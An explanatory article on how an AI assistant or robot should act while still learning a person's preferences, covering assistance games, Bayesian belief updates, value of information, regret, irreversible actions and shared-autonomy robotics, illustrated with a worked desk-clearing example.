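# How an AI assistant should act before it knows what a person wants

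## The learning period and the choices it forces

An AI assistant or household robot that starts working for someone has to act while knowing little about what that person wants. The learning period runs from first contact until the assistant's estimate of the person's preferences stops changing enough to alter its actions. Researchers in robotics and AI treat this period as a problem of decision-making under uncertainty. Everything the assistant does, including asking a question or doing nothing, helps or hinders the person now and affects what the assistant will know later.

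Take an assistant that is clearing a desk and finds a pile of papers. With probability p the pile is junk; otherwise the person wants it. The payoffs, in arbitrary units of benefit to the person, are these:

| Action | If the pile is junk | If the person wants it |
|---|---|---|
| Shred it | +10 | −100 |
| Put it in a box | +6 | −2 |
| Leave it | 0 | 0 |

The assistant can also ask, which loses 3 for the interruption but gets a true answer. Boxing a wanted pile loses only 2 because the person can get the papers back, and boxing junk gains less than shredding it because the box takes up room. If the probability that the pile is junk is p = 0.8, shredding is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, and boxing is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 2 = 4.4. So even an assistant with good reason to think the pile is probably junk should not shred it.

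### The assistance game

The usual formal model of this situation is the assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share one reward that only the person knows at the start. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the game with a set of states S, sets of actions Aᴴ for the person and Aᴿ for the assistant, and a set Θ of possible preference parameters. The parameters θ are the hidden facts that determine how good each outcome is for the person. In the desk example, θ has just two values, "junk" and "wanted".

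The game begins with a random draw of the first state and θ from a known distribution. Only the person sees θ. At each step both act, the world moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the old state and the two actions, and both receive the same reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ). Both try to maximize the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The assistant's policy, its rule for choosing actions, is πᴿ(aᴿ | h), where h is the whole history of states and actions so far. The assistant needs the history because something the person did an hour ago may be evidence about θ even if the desk no longer shows it.

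The assistant's belief b is its probability distribution over θ. When the person takes an action aᴴ in state s, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(θ) = b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ) / Z

Here πᴴ is the human model, the assistant's assumption about how a person with given preferences acts, and Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the person drops an empty envelope on the pile, and the human model gives that a probability of 0.6 if the pile is junk and 0.1 if it is wanted. The assistant's belief that the pile is junk then rises from 0.8 to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.02) = 0.96. If the human model instead assumes that the person drops envelopes anywhere, the two probabilities are equal and the same envelope leaves the belief at 0.8.

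For an assistant built on a language model, θ is more like a sentence than an entry in a list, so its possible values can't all be enumerated. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a language model propose a few hypotheses about what the user means and score each for how well it fits the conversation. The assistant then uses these weighted hypotheses in place of a full belief over θ.

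The model builds directly on two earlier ones. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) introduced the hidden-goal Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice in which the person picks a goal from a finite list (a dish to cook, a folder to open) and the assistant can observe everything except that goal. The person follows a fixed pattern of behaviour, which need not be a good one, and the assistant treats that pattern as part of its environment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the person a second player. It also proved that some best pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief, so an assistant that keeps its belief up to date can, in principle, discard the rest of the history.

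Making the person a player matters because a player has a reason to teach. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. At θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so the person would make two staples if only those items counted. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9, whereas one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 on the first two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

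A robot that misses this sort of signalling can get stuck on the wrong goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks, with the robot unsure which of two shapes the person wants. Placing a block on the side is the only good move towards the first shape, but one of two equally good moves towards the other, an L. If the robot assumes the person builds perfectly and as if alone, seeing that move raises its probability for the first shape from b to 2b / (1 + b). A starting probability of 0.3 rises only to 0.46, so the robot finishes the L. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the L, no move by the person will stop it from finishing that shape. A robot that expects the person to choose moves partly as signals can interpret the same block correctly.

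The game also assumes that the person knows θ, which is doubtful for anyone still finding out what they like. In simulations from *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), an assistant that modelled the person's learning lowered losses for most kinds of learner. An assistant that mistook a learner for someone who knew their preferences but chose slightly erratically could do worse than no assistant.

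### Learning first and acting afterwards

An obvious design is for the assistant to find out what the person wants and then do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this as a game with a learning phase and a deployment phase. The robot gets no further evidence during deployment, so any uncertainty left from the learning phase remains. They prove that the robot's best course in deployment is to maximise reward for the average θ in its belief, where θ stands for the parameters of the reward function.

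Every two-phase plan is also a policy in the full assistance game, so the best policy in the full game cannot do worse than the best two-phase plan. Shah and colleagues (2020) argued in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* that it does better. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting assistant as satisfying human preferences better than traditional reward learning does. Laidlaw and colleagues report that Shah and colleagues also showed that, once the human model is fixed, finding the best assistant amounts to solving a single-agent decision problem with a hidden state. The assistant can then compare asking, working and waiting as actions on the same scale.

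Such an assistant can plan around evidence it does not have yet. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant, REVOIR, simulates how the user would correct a given action and how much that correction would improve the next attempt. When simulated users could correct answers with little effort, REVOIR inferred that asking a question was often no better than answering at once and being corrected. In Minecraft, a building game, the assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained built walls that were too tall. When the person broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other excess blocks. Boxing the papers also relies on later correction, since a person who misses them will say so.

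It can also skip unnecessary questions. A separate learning phase aims to estimate θ accurately, though much of θ may not matter for the current task. If a stack of blank paper belongs in the drawer whatever θ is, asking about it incurs a penalty of 3 and changes nothing. REVOIR asks only when the value of information, meaning how much the answer is expected to improve later decisions, is at least as large as the penalty for asking. On simulated household tasks, it satisfied more preferences than a baseline that always asked, by around 6%. Language models played the users, so the result is better evidence about the rule for deciding when to ask than about how much interruption real people will tolerate.

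While it is learning, the assistant can usually do some work that is right under every θ that is still possible. In the Minecraft game, it can dig a foundation knowing very little about which house the person has in mind, but it needs to know much more to add the final decorations. On the desk, it can carry the mugs to the kitchen while the person sorts other papers, which reveals something about the pile. Fern and colleagues point out that a person's first few actions often reveal the goal even if the assistant does nothing. A two-phase design would spend that time only on learning.

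The best policy is still hard to compute. Fern and colleagues proved that finding it is PSPACE-complete even in their restricted model, where actions have no random effects. Nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in this class. Practical assistants therefore approximate, usually by looking only a step or two ahead, and an approximate single policy is not guaranteed to beat a well-built two-phase one.

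### Regret

Regret is the reward a policy loses over time compared with a stated standard. For the desk, a natural standard is an assistant that already knows θ, which shreds junk for a reward of 10 and leaves wanted papers alone for a reward of 0. Boxing the pile has a regret of 4 if it is junk and 2 if it is wanted. Shredding it has a regret of 0 if it is junk and 100 if it is wanted. Asking and then doing the right thing has a regret of 3 in either case.

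After the envelope, with the belief at 0.96, the expected regret is 3.92 for boxing and 4 for shredding. These averages are close, but boxing always causes a small regret. Shredding causes none in 24 cases out of 25, and in the remaining case it destroys papers the person wanted.

Papers measure regret against different standards, so a regret figure means little unless the standard is given. Fern and colleagues compare the assistant with one that knows the person's goal. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the best pair of fixed policies in hindsight, one for the person and one for the assistant, so their regret also includes losses from the two failing to understand each other. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores language models on whole conversations. A model earns 1 point for identifying what the user meant, with deductions for the words it uses and for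 useless questions. Regret is how far the model's score falls below that of a reference planner on the same task, and it rises both when the model answers too early and when it keeps asking after the meaning is clear. Models with similar accuracy differed substantially in efficiency.

Regret also measures what is lost by learning first, at least in a simple case. *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016) considers a company choosing between two website layouts over T rounds, where the average profits differ by an unknown amount Δ. Under the best plan that tests both layouts and then commits to one, regret grows like 4 log(T)/Δ, even if the company can use the data to decide when to stop testing. Under the best plan that never commits, it grows like 2 log(T)/Δ. Committing doubles the regret because the company can't switch if the layout that looked better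 during testing turns out to be worse.

The company sees its profit after each round, but an assistant may never learn how pleased the person was, so there is no reason to expect exactly a factor of two for the assistant. The cause of the loss still applies, because an assistant that has ended its learning phase cannot use what the person does next.

### Irreversible actions

An action is irreversible if its effects cannot be undone, or if undoing them would be nearly as bad as the harm itself. Shredding a signed original is irreversible, but shredding a bill that the person can print again in a minute hardly is.

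Fern and colleagues prove a limit on expected mistakes in a special case where the assistant offers help at each step and the person ignores any offer that does not suit, as with shortcuts to folders on a computer. A simple assistant offers whatever help suits the largest share of the goals still possible. Each refusal then removes at least half of the remaining probability, so the expected number of refused offers is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which is four for 16 equally likely folders. Counting mistakes is enough here because an unhelpful offer leaves the person no worse off than having no assistant. The limit would be much less useful if a mistake could be as harmful as shredding a contract, because it counts every mistake equally.

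An assistant also can't use later evidence to undo an irreversible action. In REVOIR's calculation, the value of the information from an action is the reward the assistant can expect from acting again after a correction. If the assistant shreds a pile, that value is zero for those papers. It may learn something for the next pile, but it takes a penalty of 100 for shredding this one.

### The choices at each step

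At any point in the learning period, the assistant can act on its best guess, such as by shredding the pile, or do something reversible, such as boxing it. It can ask the person for information and still make the decision itself. It can defer by leaving the pile on the chair with a note, so that the person decides. Or it can wait and watch.

Waiting is often reasonable early on. Fern and colleagues found that an assistant that scores each action by its average value across the possible goals will often choose to do nothing while the goal is very unclear, because doing nothing does not get in the way. The desk assistant is in that position at p = 0.2, where boxing is worth −0.4 and leaving the pile is worth 0.

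Deferring and asking differ most when the assistant is confident but wrong. The block-building robot would have seen little reason to ask, but the person would still have been better off making the last move. The off-switch game, a model of a robot that a person may want to shut down, isolates the choice of whether to defer.

The following sections cover these choices in the order they come up, starting with what an assistant can infer before the person has given any feedback.

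## What can be inferred before any feedback arrives

The desk assistant starts with a probability of 0.8 that the pile is junk. Before the person has reacted to anything it does, it can base that estimate on how the person has arranged the room, how they worded the request and what other people prefer. All of this evidence comes from choices people made for their own reasons, so the assistant needs a human model to interpret it.

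### How much one choice proves

The usual human model is noisily rational choice, in which a person is more likely to take a better action but does not always do so:

P(a | θ) = exp(Q(a; θ)/β) / Σ exp(Q(a′; θ)/β)

Q(a; θ) is the total reward that a person with preference parameters θ can expect after taking action a, and the sum is over every action available to them. The number β sets the amount of noise. As β approaches zero, the person always picks the best action, and when β is very large, they pick almost at random.

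Suppose the assistant arrives to find one sheet from the pile in a folder, next to a recycling bin that the person could have used instead. If the pile is wanted, filing a sheet is worth 2 more than recycling it. If the pile is junk, recycling is worth 2 more than filing. Filing is then e^(2/β) times as probable for a wanted pile as for a junk one, and the assistant's belief moves from 0.8 as follows:

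| β | P(file) if wanted | P(file) if junk | New belief that the pile is junk | Value of boxing the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.07 | −1.5 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 3.7 |

An assistant that assumes β = 0.5 should now leave the pile alone, while one that assumes β = 4 should box it much as before. Assuming too little noise can be dangerous. If the person had recycled the sheet, an assistant that assumes β = 0.5 would have raised its belief to 0.995, and shredding the whole pile would have had the highest expected value based on that one sheet.

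In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) derive this formula for a person who settles for options that are, on average, within a fixed distance of the best. (They multiply by β instead of dividing, so a higher β in their paper means a more reliable chooser.) They show that the formula covers many kinds of evidence, from demonstrations to switching a robot off, provided the assistant knows which options the person had. If there had been no recycling bin within reach, filing the sheet would be much weaker evidence. The assistant often has to guess what the options were, and they warn that a wrong guess can make the inference worse.

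### The state of the room

People have usually arranged a place to suit themselves before an assistant gets there. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses the state of such a place to infer instructions that people forget to give. In the main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and doesn't mention the vase standing in the way. The vase is intact, although Alice has been walking around the room for some time. Someone who didn't care about it would probably have broken it by now, so the robot infers that broken vases are bad and goes around it. The room's carpets would look the same whether or not Alice likes walking on them, so the robot can learn little about that from their condition.

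To make this inference, the robot considers every past that could have led to the state s₀ it now observes. It adds up their probabilities under the noisily rational model:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past | θ), over all pasts that end in s₀

It then looks for the reward parameters θ that make the observed state most probable, and adds the inferred reward to the one in the request.

An intact vase is stronger evidence that Alice values it if she has had more chances to break it. Suppose someone indifferent to the vase would break it on 3 walks in 10, and someone who values it on 1 walk in 100. After ten walks, an intact vase is (0.99/0.7)¹⁰ ≈ 32 times as probable if Alice values it. If Alice never walks near the vase, the ratio is 1 and the robot learns nothing. Shah and colleagues found that the robot broke the vase for this reason when it stood far from Alice's route but on the robot's. When the robot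 did not know where Alice had started, it avoided the vase because some of the possible routes it considered for her went by it.

What the robot infers also depends on how long it assumes Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, and if it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to avoid but misses things Alice wants done. Two apples in a basket suggest that Alice likes picking apples if she has been there for ten minutes, but not if she has had all day. In a test of this example, the robot picked apples without any instruction when it assumed the right length of time. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, since a robot might do a task it has inferred instead of the one Alice set.

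An intact vase is stronger evidence of what a person wants than a pile of papers, because keeping a vase intact takes care and leaving a pile where it is takes no effort. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. A robot can't tell from the mess how clean Bob would like the room to be. They argue that an assistant should look for what the person put effort into, and separate it from what the person could not control. In the pile of papers, only the sheet in the folder shows that kind of effort.

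The original method lists all possible pasts, so it works only in very small simulated worlds. Lindner and colleagues instead trained neural networks to simulate backwards from the present. In some cases their program could reproduce a simulated animal's skill, such as balancing on one leg, from a single snapshot. But the snapshot included the speed of every joint, and an assistant looking at a desk has no such record of movement.

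The best evidence for real rooms comes from *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025). In the study, 72 people each arranged household objects on pictured shelves, fridges and dressers six times. Ramachandruni and Chernova then removed objects from one arrangement and tested whether a program could put them back where that person had. A language model given both the person's other arrangements and the objects still in place chose the right surface 59% of the time, compared with 44% for a program given one earlier arrangement and 37% for one given only the objects still in place. The programs also differed in design, so not all of the gap is due to the extra evidence. The scores probably understate how useful the placements were, since raters tolerated most variations.

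An existing arrangement may also contain mistakes. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) deliberately misplaced two of ten objects in simulated rooms. The language-model method's accuracy fell only from 24.3% to 22.9%. Leaving objects unplaced when it should was a bigger problem for the language model. It did so for 22% of the objects that the simulated user would not have put anywhere, compared with 56% for a small model trained only on that user's past arrangements. A language model wrote the users' arrangements, so these figures may not carry over to real homes.

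### The request

A request is also evidence about θ, but an assistant can easily read too much into it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer who writes a reward function for a robot that will drive over dirt and grass. The function rewards reaching a target and penalises grass. The robot then meets lava, which the engineer never thought about. If it treats the written reward as the whole objective, it drives straight through the lava.

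Their alternative is to ask what the engineer could have wanted, given that this request seemed good for the situations they had in mind. The model is noisily rational choice again, this time applied to requests:

P(request | θ) ∝ exp(V(request; θ)/β)

V is the average true reward the robot would earn by carrying out the request literally in the situations the person had in mind. Since those situations contained no lava, V is the same whether θ penalises lava heavily or not at all. The robot therefore learns about dirt and grass from the request but remains as uncertain about lava as it was before.

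The same reasoning applies to "clear the desk". If the person was thinking of mugs and wrappers, they would have said this whether or not they wanted the pile of papers, so the belief stays at 0.8. If they were looking at the pile and expected the assistant to throw away whatever it found, they would probably have mentioned the papers if they wanted them. So the assistant needs to know what the person had in mind as well as what they said.

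A language-model agent can sometimes infer what a request leaves unstated from the situation in which it is made. In an example from *ACCORD* (2026), the user's shopping cart and the filters on the page determine which items an ambiguous request refers to. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment. Silencing every call follows the request literally, but the user may still want to receive calls from emergency contacts.

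Once the robot has identified which parts of the reward are uncertain, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it draw a sample of plausible rewards and choose the route whose worst result across the sample is best. Maximising the average reward instead would ignore how far the possible rewards disagree. In simple simulated worlds, this robot reliably avoided the lava, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when a classifier first sorted every patch of ground into dirt, grass or target. The written reward then depended on the sensor readings in a more complicated way, which made it harder to identify the uncertain parts.

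One drawback of planning for the worst case is that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold, along with unfamiliar bad ones. Another is that its choice depends on what it compares each action with. On the desk, leaving the pile is the only action that can never lose anything, so it is the cautious choice even if the pile is 99.9% likely to be junk. But if the assistant scores every action relative to boxing, leaving the pile scores −6 if it is junk and shredding it scores −98 if it is wanted, so boxing becomes the cautious choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem. One option they consider is to compare every action with staying put, which makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure.

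A request can also conflict with what the assistant infers from the state of the room, because people usually request some change and the inferred reward usually favours keeping things as they are. Shah and colleagues add a reward for the request to the inferred reward, with a weight they tune by hand. They suggest that a better assistant might tell the person about the conflict and ask what they want.

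### Other people's preferences

If the assistant has served other people, it can start with what they wanted. The standard method fits a distribution to earlier users' choices, with an average and a spread, and treats the new person as a random draw from it. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses the links between preferences. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so an answer about one changes the assistant's estimate of the other. The paper's system matched 80.8% of users' preferences and needed fewer questions than a system that used reinforcement learning, which matched 68.5%.

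A new product has no earlier users to learn from, but a language model already contains much knowledge about what people like. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) asked a language model to estimate trade-offs, such as how much a Swiss commuter would pay to save an hour of travel, and turned the answers into a starting belief about people's preferences. They tested this method on seven sets of real survey and travel data, covering choices such as cars, beer and credit cards. Before seeing any of a person's choices, the method predicted them 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than a belief with no information about preferences. The largest gains somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the uninformed belief did worse than random guessing on two of the datasets.

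The language model's knowledge was about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 people, on a measure that penalises confident mistakes. Most of that knowledge was about the task, and personal details such as age and income added little on most datasets. On three datasets, the model's advantage in accuracy over the uninformed belief disappeared after one observed choice. So a language model is useful for the first few decisions, but even a small survey of real users soon does better.

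Any such prior will mislead the assistant about an unusual person. Suppose one person in ten keeps nearly everything, so that only 8% of the piles on their desk are junk, compared with 88% for everyone else. The average is 80%, so the assistant expects a gain of 4.4 from boxing a pile, but for a keeper boxing loses 1.4 on average. An assistant that knows some people are keepers can correct this quickly. If the first two piles turn out to be wanted, the probability that this person is a keeper rises from 10% to 87%, and the assistant should leave the third pile alone. If it had started by assuming that one person in a thousand is a keeper, it would need to see five wanted piles before stopping. An assistant that knows only the average and treats each pile separately would keep boxing, however many piles turned out to be wanted.

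Sorting people by visible traits may not help. In *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026), methods that pooled users by faculty stopped improving when people in the same faculty wanted opposite things. A prior from earlier users worked well when the new users resembled them, but when the two groups differed greatly, it no longer helped the users the system served worst. A useful check, from *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), is to scramble the preferences so that no user's choices carry information about another's, then test whether the system does worse than one that learns about each user separately.

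### People who are still finding out what they like

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a robot helps a person choose among options whose average rewards the person doesn't know, such as ways of arranging a desk. In each round the person suggests an option, and the robot decides which one to try. Only the person sees how good the result was.

If the person knew what they liked and only occasionally suggested the wrong option, the robot could do well by always picking the option they suggest most often. But this rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning what they like. Suppose they try one layout, find it acceptable and suggest it again. The robot takes the repetition as proof of a preference and keeps choosing that layout, so neither of them tries a better one.

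In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, an assistant that treated learners as if their preferences were settled left four of the five kinds of learner worse off than with no help. Assuming the wrong kind of learner was usually less harmful than assuming no learning, but it could still make things worse.

In the simulations, when the robot could either act or let the person act, the best policy it found had three stages. The robot first tried the options evenly so that the person could find out what they liked, then watched what the person chose, and finally stuck with the apparent favourite. People whose choices revealed more about their experiences were easier to help. For example, the simple strategy of repeating an option after a good result and switching after a bad one works poorly alone, but with the robot's help it came close to the best unaided strategy, because every choice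 showed the robot how the last round had gone.

These learners were short computer programs, and real people may learn differently. A bad option in the simulation also affects only one round. A desk assistant could reasonably put the papers in a tray one week and a drawer the next, but it should not shred them as a test, because shredding can't be undone.

### How a bad first belief shows itself

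An assistant can detect some of its bad assumptions before the person does anything more. Shah and colleagues found that a robot that was wrong about how long Alice had been acting could often detect that no past of that length led from her known starting point to the present state. Implausible numbers are another warning. One language model that Arcanjo and colleagues tried gave absurdly large sums for what people would pay. On two of the three datasets used for that test, its starting beliefs were worse than having no information, according to the measure that penalises confident mistakes.

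Otherwise the assistant has to check how well it predicts the person's next choice, because it never sees the true rewards and so can't directly measure the error in its estimate of them. A sound belief should on average improve with evidence. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, a robot wrongly assumed that the person already knew their own preferences. After it watched five choices, its estimate of the rewards was worse than when it started for three of the five kinds of learner.

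A starting belief should be judged on its confidence as well as its accuracy. Arcanjo and colleagues built one for Chinese car buyers from a language model and the buyers' personal details. It picked the right car 43.6% of the time, against 36.3% for the uninformed belief, but scored worse overall because its wrong predictions were so confident. Language models also tend to understate their uncertainty. The ranges the model gave had to be made about 16 times wider before the assistant could learn from new choices at a normal speed. A belief that hardly changes when the person keeps doing unexpected things is probably too narrow.

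The desk assistant can apply the same test. After the envelope, it believed with probability 0.96 that the pile was junk. If predictions made with that confidence fail more than about one time in five, the assistant would get a better logarithmic score by assigning every pile a probability of 0.5. Predictions can also fail because the model lacks a feature that the person cares about, and a more cautious prior will not fix that. Until the assistant knows the cause, it is safer to return to 0.5, where boxing the pile is still worth 2 and shredding it −45.

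## Starting to help while the goal is still unclear

While an assistant is unsure of the goal, an action can be worth taking even if it doesn't help with every possible goal. Suppose the person has told the desk assistant to get the desk ready without saying what for. The assistant gives drawing a probability of 0.4, a meal 0.35 and a video call 0.25. Its next action could have these payoffs:

| Next action | Drawing (0.4) | Meal (0.35) | Video call (0.25) | Average |
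|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay out drawing paper | +6 | −2 | −2 | 1.2 |
| Set out plates | −2 | +6 | −2 | 0.8 |
| Set up the camera | −2 | −2 | +6 | 0 |
| Carry the mugs to the kitchen | +3 | +3 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Carrying the mugs away has the highest average value, even though it isn't the best action for any single purpose. An assistant that serves only the most likely purpose lays out paper, which averages 1.2. One that waits until it is 90% sure gains nothing in the meantime, and the person may move the mugs first. A 90% threshold is too strict even for laying out paper. If evidence for drawing builds up while the other two purposes keep their relative odds, laying out paper becomes a better next action than carrying the mugs away once drawing is about 56% likely.

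Robotics researchers have studied this choice for years in machines that a person and a computer steer together.

### Predicting one goal and then helping

In shared control, also called shared autonomy, a person steers a robot with a joystick or similar device and the robot adds its own movements. Many of these robots are arms or wheelchairs for people with disabilities. The input devices these people use often send noisy signals and control fewer directions of movement than the robot has. The robot can detect the objects on a table, but it is not told which one the person is reaching for.

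Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treat many such systems as versions of one formula:

movement = (1 − α)U + αP

U is the person's command, P is the movement the robot would make towards the goal it has predicted, and α sets how much control the robot takes, from none at α = 0 to full control at α = 1. Most systems raise α as the robot becomes more confident in its prediction.

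*Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) describes an earlier experiment on how quickly α should rise. Eight students used their own arm movements to make a robot called HERB grasp the farther of two objects. In a timid mode, α rose with the robot's confidence but stopped at a ceiling, so the student never lost control. In an aggressive mode, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a minimum. The experiment also varied how hard the grasp was and whether the robot was heading for the right object.

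On hard grasps with a correct prediction, every student was faster with aggressive help and preferred it. When the prediction was wrong, they were faster with timid help and clearly preferred it. On easy grasps with a correct prediction, the two modes took about the same time and opinions were split, with some students choosing the timid mode because they felt more in control. The average task in the experiment took about 28 seconds. Wrong predictions added 30.1 seconds on average and did the most harm when the help was aggressive.

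Dragan and Srinivasa made the robot wrong on purpose, so these figures measure the effect of an error but not how often errors would occur. But the robot's confidence measure could easily have produced such errors. Confidence was max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance from the hand to the predicted object and D is a fixed limit. The robot would therefore become more confident about a bottle as someone's hand approached it, even if they were reaching for a box behind it. In their 2013 paper, they conclude that α should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is.

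Averaging two commands can also go wrong when each is sensible. If a person steers right around an obstacle and the robot plans to go left, the average leads straight into it. *Robot Trajectron V2* (Song, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that avoids this by predicting several routes the person might take and combining the command with the route that fits it best. In tests that included people using keyboards and monkeys using neural implants, the controller estimated intent better than earlier methods. The paper also points out that a sudden change of command may be noise or a change of mind. Some controllers return control to the user whenever the disagreement exceeds a fixed threshold, but even a large disagreement may be unintended.

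### Acting on the whole belief

A robot that waits to predict a single goal gives little help while it is unsure, which on a crowded table may be most of the reach. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a robot that helps with all the likely goals at once. If the robot's hand is some way back from two equally likely objects, the robot can still help by moving forward, because that brings the hand closer to both. Once the hand is directly between them, no movement helps with both, and the robot needs the person to show which way to go.

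Their method repeats four steps:

1. The robot reads the joystick and updates the probability b(g) of each goal g by Bayes' rule. The human model is a form of noisily rational choice, so an input that leads efficiently to the cup is evidence for the cup.
2. For each goal, the robot computes Q_g(x, a, u), the total cost still to come if it makes movement a from position x, the person's command is u, and g is certainly the goal.
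3. It averages these costs over its belief: Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) Q_g(x, a, u).
4. It moves in the direction that lowers the average cost.

The last column of the desk table is the same calculation with rewards in place of costs.

In the first step, the robot counts only the person's inputs as evidence. If it also counted its own movement towards the cup, it would become more confident that the person wanted the cup just because it had already favoured that goal. The cost in the second step includes a penalty for departing from the person's command. To keep this step's calculation simple, Javdani and colleagues assume that the person will let go of the joystick and the robot will finish the job.

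In "hindsight optimisation", the robot plans as if it will know the goal for certain one step later. This lets it plan for each goal separately, which is fast, but it never acts in order to learn the goal. Asking a question has no value in the calculation because the robot assumes the answer will arrive anyway. Javdani and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a person with a joystick constantly supplies new evidence and would probably find questions frustrating. A desk assistant gets no such evidence while it works and the person is in another room.

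Ten people with experience in robotics tested the method by using a robot arm to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. Each person used both hindsight optimisation and ordinary blending, and half started with one and half with the other. Both systems predicted goals in the same way, so any difference came from how they helped. People finished significantly faster and used significantly less joystick input with hindsight optimisation than with blending.

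People noticed that hindsight optimisation was faster, but they showed no sign of preferring it to blending. On a seven-point scale, they rated their willingness to use hindsight optimisation at 4.1 and blending at 4.9. Asked to choose between them, where 1 meant blending and 4 meant no preference, they averaged 2.9. Neither result was statistically significant with ten people, so the experiment doesn't establish that users prefer blending.

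The main complaint was a loss of control. Movement recordings showed that some people who liked the method let the robot do most of the reaching and only nudged it towards the right object. People who preferred blending often pushed against the robot. In assistance-game terms, the feeling of control was part of what these people wanted, and the robot gave it the same weight for everyone. Javdani and colleagues suggest learning that weight for each user. In modelling users, they also assume that people steer as if the robot were not helping, which is plainly untrue of those who changed their strategy to use the help.

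People may also keep steering because they can't see what the robot has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is almost sure the user wants a tissue, but whose most efficient path to it could equally lead to a cup. The user can't tell whether to let go of the joystick. The paper proposes that the robot move more obviously towards the tissue. This conflicts with hindsight optimisation early in a reach, because a movement that serves every goal doesn't show the person which one the robot favours.

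### Goals that are not on the list

Javdani and colleagues' robot averages over a fixed list of goals, so it can't help properly with a goal that isn't on the list. Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, have a language model write the list and revise it as the work goes on. After the person steers the arm to open an oven, for instance, the new list might include putting food in. The robot compares the person's joystick movements with the movement each goal would call for, and raises the probability of the goals that match. If none matches, it returns full control to the person.

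In a study, 12 people doing tasks at a table spent less time steering and were more satisfied with this system than with existing methods. They still had to correct fine movements because the language model's code for carrying out each goal was imperfect. The robot considers a much wider range of goals than the 2015 robot did, but it returns to the older approach of helping only with the likeliest one, so it may miss a movement that would serve several goals.

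In *Assistron* (2026), users rearrange objects to match a picture that the robot has not seen, and the robot infers each intended action from their spoken commands as well as their joystick input.

### A building game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

With only three objects on the table, Javdani and colleagues could average over the goals exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues set out to train an assistant for a problem with far too many goals to list. In their version of Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. The person sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house, while the assistant sees only the blocks and what the person does. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Laidlaw and colleagues used houses from a collection that people had built freely in Minecraft, and set some aside for testing.

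The preference parameters θ are the blueprint. Both players earn 1 point for every block that either of them correctly places or breaks, and both lose 1 point for every mistake. An action with probability q of being correct is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, so the assistant should act whenever q is above one half.

This explains why the assistant can dig a foundation so early. Once the person has marked out part of the outline, most of the ground inside it probably has to be dug out. If q is 0.9, digging out a block is worth 0.8. The assistant doesn't need to know whether the floor will be stone or wood, because the earth has to come out either way. It needs to know both the location and the material to place a decoration. If there is a 30% chance that a block belongs at some spot on the roof, and a 40% chance that it would be brick, then placing a brick there has a 0.12 probability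 of being correct and is worth −0.76. The assistant should build something else until it has seen more.

### How training can produce an assistant that does nothing

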